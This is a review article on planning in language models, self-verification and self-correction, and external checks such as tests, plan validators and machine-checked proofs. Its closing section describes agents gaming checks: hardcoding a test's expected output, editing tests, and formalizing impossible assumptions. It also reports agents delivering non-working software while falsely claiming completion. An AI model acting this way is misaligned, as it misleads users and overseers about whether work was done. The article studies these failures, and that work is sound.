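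Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have no global plan, which goes further than the evidence. Someone who decides to go through the digits one at a time and keep a tally has a complete plan, but won't know the answer until the last digit. A probe for the answer would fail in that case too. It could also miss a plan stored in a form it can't read. The results are better evidence against the narrower idea that the model solves these problems before it writes the steps.

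### Stories and agents

Stories let researchers test for planning further ahead than a line of verse does. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. They labelled each main event by whether it changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. For at least the next four events, probes predicted the kind of event better than a guess based on overall frequency. But their advantage over predictors that saw only the text so far was significant only for the next event. The longer-range signal may therefore reflect only what a careful reader could infer from the story so far.

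Jung and colleagues then tried to change the stories by pushing the activations towards events that affect relationships. This worked at high strengths in OLMo-3.1-32B but not in Gemma-4-31B, although the probes had done best on Gemma. Even the OLMo result is weak evidence of planning, because they pushed the activations at every token. A constant push can change a story throughout without any early decision about how it will go.

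*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to real agents. It tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B as agents that had up to 24 moves to cross a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles, or up to 15 steps to buy a suitable product in a simulated online shop. The study compared the model's choices with a probe's ranking of the available actions by how well they would turn out. In the grid, the model preferred a worse move while the probe identified the best one in 34–58% of states. The reverse happened in fewer than 2%. In the shop, the model chose the worse of two products while the probe ranked them correctly in about 40–44% of cases.

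The agents often moved back and forth between the same places, so evaluating the next move well was evidently not enough to reach the goal. Luo and colleagues made some use of the neglected information by adjusting the activations in the way they normally differ between actions of different value. This raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1. However, a model can rank next actions by their likely outcomes without representing the steps that follow.

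These distances are much shorter than those in practical agent work. The planned noun comes one word after "an", and the rhyme in Ma and Rui's couplets comes about eight tokens after the line break. A coding agent may write thousands of tokens, and its later steps depend on test results that do not exist when it starts. It can also write its plan into the prompt, which reduces the need to keep one in its activations. Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

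Hanna and Ameisen expect latent planning to grow with scale and suspect that reinforcement learning encourages it. In ordinary training, a model that would have written "a" before "accountant" is still given the correct "an" and continues from there. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake, so it gains more from planning ahead. They did not test this idea. Xu and colleagues found no sign of the parity answer in the smaller model they probed before it had counted the last digit, even though that model had learned its tasks through reinforcement learning.

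## Can a model reliably check its own work?

Even a model that planned nothing in advance can reread its output and look for mistakes. Models do this fairly well when the check is a short mechanical procedure, and training has made them better at it. On many other tasks, a model's approval of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

### When is checking easier than solving?

The usual argument for self-verification is that checking an answer takes less work than finding it. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to give every point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for every network, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. *Variation in Verification* (2025) calls this difference "verification asymmetry". *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains it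 in terms of search. A solver can always propose candidates and check each one, so the extra work in solving is the search. It is still unknown whether a clever method can always avoid that search, which is the P versus NP question.

The argument does not hold for every question. A Blocksworld plan is easy to check for validity, but checking that it is the shortest plan means ruling out every shorter one. Checking the answer to the cafeteria problem takes about as much arithmetic as solving it. A model that can't answer a factual question from memory may also be unable to check an answer to it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Qwen-2 was no better at checking than at answering on a set of factual questions, though it argues that this does not rule out an advantage for checking on facts in general.

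An efficient procedure also helps only if the model follows it. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) object that a problem's computational complexity should matter little to a model that mostly retrieves text similar to its training data.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence that checking is easier for models than solving. Three models checked their own solutions to hard mathematics problems step by step, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly. This is a weak test, because a checker that approved every step would get the same score as the solver. A higher score shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

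### What is an imperfect check worth?

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It then checks each answer, accepting 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so 77% of the accepted answers are right.

If the model checks the accepted answers again, with the same error rates but independent errors, it accepts 90% of the 54 right answers and 40% of the 16 wrong ones. This raises the share of right answers from 77% to 88%. If it makes the same errors as in the first check, it accepts the same 70 answers and the share stays at 77%. If it repeats its first judgment half the time and judges independently the other half, the share is 82%.

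The table shows what happens when an answer needs several approvals, all with independent errors.

| Approvals needed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 54 | 16 | 77% |
| 2 | 48.6 | 6.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 43.7 | 2.6 | 94% |
| 10 | 20.9 | 0.004 | Over 99.9% |

Extra checks also reject correct answers. Requiring ten approvals blocks almost all wrong answers, but also about two-thirds of the right ones.

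Repeated checks by one model are unlikely to be independent, because they use the same weights and often the same text. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models reflected on their failures at an open-ended task and tried again. Across 567 of these attempts, they repeated the same category of failure 85% of the time. In one case, o4-mini restated the rule against copying existing test questions while choosing a question that the rule prohibited.

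The same problem limits recursive self-checking, in which a model checks its answer, then checks that check, and so on. If the model misreads the question the same way while answering and checking, it will probably approve both the answer and the check on a third look. Another check helps only if it adds something new, such as a different method of calculation.

Many systems use a simpler loop, in which the model tries again until its check accepts an answer. If every attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the accepted answer is right 77% of the time. Allowing more rounds produces more accepted answers but doesn't make them more reliable. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found a similar effect in knockout tournaments between a model's answers. The gain generally shrank from round to round because a growing share of the surviving answers had benefited from the check's errors.

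Self-correction adds a further risk because the model replaces the answers it rejects. In the example, it rejects 30 answers, 6 of which were right, so accuracy improves only if more than 6 of the 30 replacements (20%) are right. A check that helps a weak model can also lower the accuracy of a strong one. If the model had started with 95 right answers, the same check would reject 9.5 right ones and 3 wrong ones, and 76% of the replacements would have to be right to keep accuracy the same.

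### Self-correction from GPT-4 to newer models

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) tested whether models can correct their own answers. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in its context. On grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, perhaps because the request for a review prompted it to pick a different option. Other wordings of the request changed the size of the drop but did not raise accuracy.

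Earlier studies had reported improvements from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains came from using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When they did the same, GPT-4's accuracy on the word problems rose to 97.5%, because the procedure could no longer replace a right answer. They also compared methods that each used nine responses per problem. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating one another reached 83.0%, while taking the most common of nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

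Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 more rounds and harder tasks. GPT-4 proposed a solution, then checked it in a separate query. If GPT-4 found a fault, the next prompt included the criticism and all earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they replaced GPT-4's check with a sound verifier, a program that is always right about whether a solution is correct. The table shows the results on 100 tasks per domain and the error rates of GPT-4's check, which they measured separately.

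| Domain | First answer right | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks and reports the first error | Right answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (making 24 from four numbers) | 5% | 3% | 38% | 21% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 96% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 15% | 19% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 97% | 0.5% |

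Graph colourings are easy to check, but GPT-4 approved only 4% of the correct ones and 7% of the incorrect ones, so its approval was, if anything, weak evidence that a colouring was wrong. When it rejected correct colourings, it often cited links that did not exist.

GPT-4's check looks much better in the Game of 24, but most of its first answers were wrong. If 5% of answers are right, a check with these error rates accepts about four right answers for every ten wrong ones. Only in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 made a fair number of valid plans and rejected few of them, did checking its own work help. (The paper gives the Blocksworld check an overall accuracy of 71.8%, but its own counts of errors imply 82.4%.)

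Much of the program's benefit came from allowing GPT-4 more attempts and reliably recognising a correct one. When GPT-4 received the same prompt up to 15 times, with no feedback, the program found a correct answer among its attempts on 40% of colouring tasks and 68% of Blocksworld tasks.

Newer models have had more success. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. One task was SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. It is hard to solve in general, but a model can check an answer clause by clause. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94%, and Mistral Large from 35% to 65%. On average, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

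The results were weaker on questions that are harder to check. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 11% of its answers but changed 8.5% from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions from a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it introduced slightly more errors than it corrected.

Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a fresh attempt, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation rather than checking. On SAT, though, the models changed wrong answers and kept right ones so consistently that they were probably checking.

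### The same error in a different role

A model that leaves an error in place may be unable to recognise it, or may be able to recognise it but fail to check for it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguished between these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and suggests that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model has to continue a reply of its own that begins by stating that the answer is 3. Both versions contain the same words, so a model that corrects only the user's mistake evidently has the knowledge to correct its own.

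Tsui calls the difference the blind spot and defines it as 1 − *m*/*u*, where *m* is the model's accuracy after an error in its own reply and *u* is its accuracy after the same error in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average across 14 open models without a reasoning phase was 64.5%. This is a relative gap, not the share of their own errors that the models failed to correct.

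Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. After an error in its own reply, Qwen3-32B in non-thinking mode reached the right answer in only 4.5% of cases. The rate was 79% with "Wait" and 89% in thinking mode. Every reply in this test contained an error, so the test didn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Planted errors may also differ from a model's natural ones. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the errors they missed, so a reminder to check would probably help less in ordinary use than it did in the main experiment.

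In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's written reasoning and told the model to audit its work. In other versions, they also repeated the step as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. They counted a success only if the model explicitly identified the step as wrong.

Llama-3.3-70B never caught the error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but caught it 87% of the time when it also appeared as a memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one role outside the model's own reasoning produced a significant improvement, of 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 problems, all chosen because the model had let the error stand when it was not told to audit.

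Repeating the step could have helped just by drawing attention to it. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated it within Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning, which raised the rate by only 7 points. Putting it in brackets or other neutral markers raised the rate from 17% to between 33% and 40%, and presenting it as a memory raised it to 70%. The role itself therefore seems to matter.

Moving the error did not significantly change how often the final answer was right. Models often recalculated the correct value without mentioning the mistake, so the experiment is better evidence of whether they report errors than of whether they recover from them. An unreported error can still cause problems for an agent if a later step reads the old value.

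Reasoning models showed much less of this asymmetry in both studies. Tsui found small or negative blind spots in them. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 identified the error every time, wherever it appeared.

### Picking the right answer from several attempts

A model can also use self-verification to choose among several of its own answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures how well a system chooses using the generation-verification gap, which is the share of problems where at least one of *K* attempts is right, minus the share where the system picks a right one.

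*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, ICML 2026) tested how well models pick a right answer from their own attempts, using 86 competition mathematics problems with eight attempts at each. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but picked a right one on only 41.9%. Its choices achieved 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a single attempt, which implies that single attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. The model's judgement was therefore useful but fell far short of perfect selection. Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of the possible improvement.

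Jain reports that the gap widens as models get better at solving problems, but the comparison covers only two models, which is weak evidence for a trend. The effects of using another model as the checker are also uncertain. A stronger checker raised accuracy by 3.5 points, or only about three problems, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points, or about two problems.

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used larger samples and measured how much more likely a checker is to approve a right answer than a wrong one. In the example of the 100 answers, a right answer is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely to be approved. When small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters checked their own answers, this ratio was 1.6 on grade-school problems and 1.3 on harder ones.

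Each model answered every problem four times. On the grade-school problems, an answer with three votes was right 78% of the time (odds of about 3.5 to 1), and an answer with one vote was right 10% of the time (odds of about 0.11 to 1). To justify choosing the single-vote answer over the majority, a self-check would have to be more than 3.5/0.11, or about 32, times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. The models' self-checks fell far short of that ratio, and using them lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points compared with a simple vote.

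With the same prompt and answers, the much larger gpt-oss-120b reached a ratio of 47.5 on the grade-school problems, and using it as the checker raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.9 points across three benchmarks. But Agrawal and colleagues did not test how many problems the model would have solved by itself, so some of the gain may come from its ability to work out the answer.

The small models often picked out the right part of a problem but still misjudged it. In one problem, a person earns $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. The model quoted this condition correctly, then approved a solution that counted every mowing, including the first four.

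### How does training produce checking?

In reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, the model writes several chains of thought for a problem whose answer is known. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful chains more likely. If chains in which the model recalculates a doubtful step succeed more often, the model learns to recalculate more, without anyone having to label individual checks. But because the reward depends only on the final answer, a pointless "wait" in a successful chain also becomes more likely.

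Models can learn to check their work from text written by reasoning models. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in training data. The median example contained none in each of five ordinary instruction datasets, but 30 and 170 in two datasets written by reasoning models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76%. The tests were about mathematics but more than 98% of the examples were not, so the model had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematical knowledge.

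A model trained with rewards for correct final answers can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a proof has no final number to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way often declare proofs valid despite obvious flaws, so they trained a model to check proofs.

1. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal errors. The checker had to list a proof's problems and predict its score, and earned 1 minus the difference between its score and the human one.
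2. This left a loophole, because the checker could give a bad proof the right score while citing problems that did not exist. The researchers trained another checker to judge whether the cited problems were real, and made its verdict part of the reward. The average quality of the criticisms, as this second checker judged it, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.
3. They then trained a model to write proofs and assess them in the same response. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws.

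The final reward weights proof quality at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. If a proof deserves a 0 and the model scores it 0 with a sound explanation, the reward is 0.24. If the model gives that proof a perfect score, the reward is 0. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1. The model therefore gains most by fixing flaws, but still gains something by reporting those it can't fix.

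On the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs.

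Checking a proof many times with the same model can help if the checks' errors vary. If each check has an independent 10% chance of detecting a subtle flaw, at least one of 64 checks will detect it 99.9% of the time. But if each also has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a correct proof, only about 4% of correct proofs will pass all 64. It is therefore essential to train the checker not to report flaws that don't exist.

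DeepSeekMath-V2 is good evidence that models can learn to verify their own work in a difficult subject. It needed expert judgements at first, but in the last two rounds of training its own repeated checks replaced human labels entirely. These results may not carry over to agents, because they come from proofs, where every step is written out, while an agent's mistake may depend on a file it never opened.

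### Do written words of doubt reflect real checks?

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me double-check" after reaching an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models and marked each point where a chain reached an answer. In over 90% of cases, the text that followed either kept a correct answer or repeated the same wrong one. Corrections of a wrong answer usually made up less than 2% of cases. These later passages accounted for 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

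A good check should confirm an answer that is already right, so a high rate of confirmation doesn't prove that the checks are useless. The method also misses any mistake that a model corrects before reaching its first answer. But the small gain in accuracy suggests that most of the text after the first answer is unnecessary. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) likewise found that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers after checking them, and all five corrections were to formatting.

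Kang and colleagues also trained models on chains cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but nearly all the difference came from better first answers. Training on many re-examinations seems to have made the models better at solving problems rather than at fixing mistakes.

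d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in the middle of more than a million chains of thought, which they collected while training models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Such changes occurred in about 6% of chains, did not become more common with training, and usually went with lower accuracy. This does not show that changing strategy is harmful, because a model is more likely to change course when a problem is going badly.

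Researchers got better results by choosing when the model should reconsider. They measured its uncertainty about each token it wrote, then prompted it to reconsider uncertain answers. This raised accuracy on competition-style mathematics by 8.4 points. A model's internal uncertainty may therefore be a better signal of when to check than the doubts it expresses in writing.

The most direct test of whether a model uses a written step is to change the step and see whether the answer changes. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the numbers in a chain of thought and measured the model's confidence in its original answer. They tested each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with errors in them, and averaged the two effects. The second test is needed because a check may seem irrelevant when the earlier steps are correct. If those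 steps contain errors but the check still gives the correct value, a model that uses the check should recover.

The models sometimes acted on a check, and sometimes ignored it and gave the wrong answer. On a set of mathematics problems, over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's changed the model's confidence by no more than half a percentage point. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were explicit checks. A small change in confidence does not prove that the model did no checking, since a check that finds no error and doesn't restate the result could also have little effect.

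Zhao and colleagues also shifted a model's activations towards those typical of influential steps, which could make the model use a check it had been ignoring. In some cases, the model then corrected the earlier error.

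## What changes when tools do the checking?

An external verifier can catch mistakes that the model would accept as correct, as it did with GPT-4's Blocksworld plans. But the model still has to decide when to run a check, often write the check itself, and work out what a failure means. Even a perfect check covers only what it was written to test, so an agent can pass without doing what the user wanted.

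### Propose, check, report, revise

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives this loop a formal design called LLM-Modulo.

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A translation step, which a language model can also do, puts the plan into the format each checker needs.
3. A set of "critics" examines the plan. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible or whether a trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge things like style, and may be language models themselves.
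4. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system can return it. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again.

A critic can report only that the plan failed, name one error, or list every error. It can also suggest part of a better plan.

An expert approves the description of the domain's actions, and the user fills in whatever the request left out. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop of proposing and checking plans, partly because someone who repeatedly prompts a model can steer it to the answer without noticing.

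The design is sound, meaning it never returns an invalid plan, as long as its hard critics are sound. As *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) also notes, whether it finds a plan depends on the model, because the critics can only accept what the model proposes. When the model received error reports from VAL, the plan validator from the competition tests, for up to 15 rounds, its success rate rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a delivery domain. It reached only about 10% in Blocksworld with disguised names. VAL let no invalid plans through there either, but the model rarely proposed a valid one.

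The claim in the paper's title is harder to defend now that reasoning models match conventional planners on competition tasks, but the models' plans still need checking. Kambhampati and colleagues see the loop as most useful for problems that no single planner's language can express, such as planning a trip around a budget, a timetable and a traveller's tastes.

### Sound and partial verifiers

A sound verifier never passes a wrong answer to the question posed, so its false acceptance rate is zero. VAL is sound for plans in a formally described domain. A test suite is only a partial verifier, because a faulty program passes if it fails only on inputs the suite doesn't try.

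Suppose an agent keeps trying until a check accepts its answer. Each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the check passes every right answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones. The accepted answer is then right with probability *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Chance that one attempt is right | Sound verifier | Passes 5% of wrong answers | Passes 25% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 97% | 86% |
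| 10% | 100% | 69% | 31% |
| 1% | 100% | 17% | 4% |

A test suite that is reliable on easy tasks can be nearly worthless on hard ones, where the agent makes many wrong attempts and each might pass. A sound verifier, which never accepts a wrong answer, doesn't have this problem, although it may never accept anything on a hard task.

A sound tool can still solve the wrong problem. When Monti and colleagues gave reasoning models tools for parsing, validating and solving their Sokoban corridors, results improved only modestly. If a model miscounted the squares when describing the corridor, the solver could return a valid plan for a corridor of a different length.

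### What the model still has to do

Suppose an agent has just edited `parse_date`, the function from the earlier example. To benefit from a check, it has to decide to run one, pick a suitable tool, write a test if none exists, read the result, and trace any failure to its cause.

Reinforcement learning does not necessarily teach a model to decide to use a tool. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images and can call a Python interpreter, a web search or a zoom tool. These tools mostly supply information rather than check answers, but the models must still decide whether to call one. They used a tool in only 20–35% of their attempts, and this share did not grow with training.

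The training method may explain why. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and the software compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose two attempts use a tool and fail, while three of the other six succeed. The average reward is 3/8. Both tool-using attempts fall below it, so training makes everything in them less likely, including a tool call that may have been sensible. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

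Kang and colleagues found that every attempt using tools failed on about 40% of questions, while every attempt without tools failed on 25%. This doesn't show that tools made the answers worse, because fewer attempts used tools, and a small group is more likely to fail completely by chance. If every attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, a group of two would fail completely 49% of the time and a group of six 12%.

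One remedy for failed tool calls keeps the model's reasoning up to the failed call and generates new calls from that point. Across nine benchmarks, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 1.8 percentage points over ordinary training. The gain is small, but adding 25% more attempts this way worked better than doubling the number of ordinary attempts.

Many automated bug-finding tools look for crashes, so they would miss the original fault in `parse_date`, which returned the wrong date without any error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures these tools detect. The paper compares four ways of finding logic bugs with language models and reports that the simplest worked best.

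*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents benefit from writing their own tests, using runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74% of the issues and wrote new test files for 84% of them. GPT-5.2 solved 72% and wrote new test files for only 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63% and wrote them for 98%.

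These models differ in many ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four of them.

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

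None of the differences in issues solved is statistically significant. However, both models told not to write tests solved slightly fewer issues, and the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Each model attempted each issue only once per instruction. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or short commands of their own, so the study suggests that new test files add little to those checks, not that running code is useless.

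The content of the files may be one reason. In solved tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests, it averaged about 20 statements that print a value and only 5 that check a condition. A printed value can be useful, but the model has to judge whether it is right, so the process again relies on self-verification.

The tests also gave little warning of failure. Commands that ran the agents' own test files ended in an error about 21% of the time on unsolved issues and about 20% of the time on solved ones. Errors can have causes other than a failed test, so these figures are only a rough guide to what the tests detected.

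Agents can write more useful checks when finding bugs is the whole task. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that works out general properties a piece of code should have, then tests them on many generated inputs. For instance, sorting a list twice should give the same result as sorting it once. The agent found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas, and developers have fixed several. But a failed check may mean either that the code is wrong or that the agent has misunderstood what the code should do, so the researchers validated its findings extensively by hand before reporting them.

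In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3 to translate a logic textbook into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The agent left out the final condition of one definition. Lean accepted the incomplete definition, even though it allowed invalid inferences. Later, the agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that relied on this definition, and it couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Lean correctly rejected each attempted proof, but only a human expert traced the problem to the missing condition.

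### Proofs that a computer checks

A machine-checked proof is the strongest kind of external check. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. Even thousands of failed attempts don't make the final result less reliable.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs and watch for crashes. They turned what each test checks into a property of the compiled program. The property is that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the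 kernel of the Rocq proof system checked them.

Fuzzing can't establish such a property because there are too many inputs to test. There are 2<sup>64</sup> possible eight-byte inputs alone, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years. A proof covers every input. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), proving the property took about 180 million lines of Rocq, and in the process Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

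According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers 239 entry points rather than every way of using the libraries. It also assumes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a formal model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design much less common than x86. The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. Later the same month, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers an entire x86 program running as a Linux process.

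### Is the proved property the one the user wanted?

A proof that `parse_date` never crashes could be valid even if the function turns 3 April into 4 March. The kernel checks only that proof, which doesn't cover which date the user meant.

kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a compression program with a proof that decompressing any compressed data under one gigabyte returns the original. This more demanding property is closer to what a user wants, and it rules out many bugs. But it would also hold if the compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged, so the proof doesn't establish that the program makes anything smaller.

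Mathematics has an advantage here, because people often agree on the statement long before anyone proves it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. Claude wrote the proof largely autonomously in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, but to understand what it establishes, a mathematician can concentrate on the statement and the definitions behind it.

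The statement to be proved about software is seldom so short. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checks. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and formal descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library.

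*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) separates this problem from that of whether the formal model describes the real program. It cites a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the database Etcd's version of Raft, a method for keeping copies of data in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the model in the original Raft paper. Claude's version passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Leading AI models wrote formal models that scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

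The library and Signal proofs largely avoid that problem because they are about the compiled code, but they still depend on an accurate description of the processor and on people choosing the right property to prove. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified".

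### Passing a check without doing the task

An agent could also make the `parse_date` test pass by adding a line that returns 3 April whenever the input is exactly "03/04/2025", and another for the test's year-first date. Every other date would still come out wrong. If the agent can edit the test, it can change the expected answer instead.

Reinforcement learning can encourage such shortcuts when the reward comes from the same tests, because a shortcut gets the same reward as a real repair. Suppose an agent finds a real repair in 1% of its attempts at a hard task and a shortcut in another 1%. Half of the rewarded attempts are then shortcuts, and training makes both shortcuts and real repairs more likely.

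*Building to the Test* (2026) summarizes the problem in its subtitle, "Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested". *AgentSWE* (2026) measured its effects by having coding agents build or improve other agents to meet a written requirement, then testing the results on cases the builders had not seen. The best average score was 19.1 for creating an agent and 31.6 for editing one. The builders often fitted their work to the visible cases, delivered software that looked complete but didn't work, and claimed to have finished work when their own records showed otherwise. The scores don't measure how often the builders cheated, since a builder that honestly tries to meet the requirement can also do badly on new cases.

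Something similar happens with formal proofs. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, a model had to formalize a deliberately false step: if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. A system that rewards provable statements would reward this formalization even if the mistake was unintentional.

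Such errors are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translations, but only 60.5% of all the translations were faithful to the original. So at least 29% passed the check but stated something different.

Using another model as a judge catches some of these failures, but in a study of program specifications, also cited by Tolmach and Klaus, model judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Feng and colleagues' textbook system checked more thoroughly, searching for counterexamples to each definition and flagging theorems that were true for trivial reasons. Human experts still spent about six months of combined working time and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, assumptions and core theorems.

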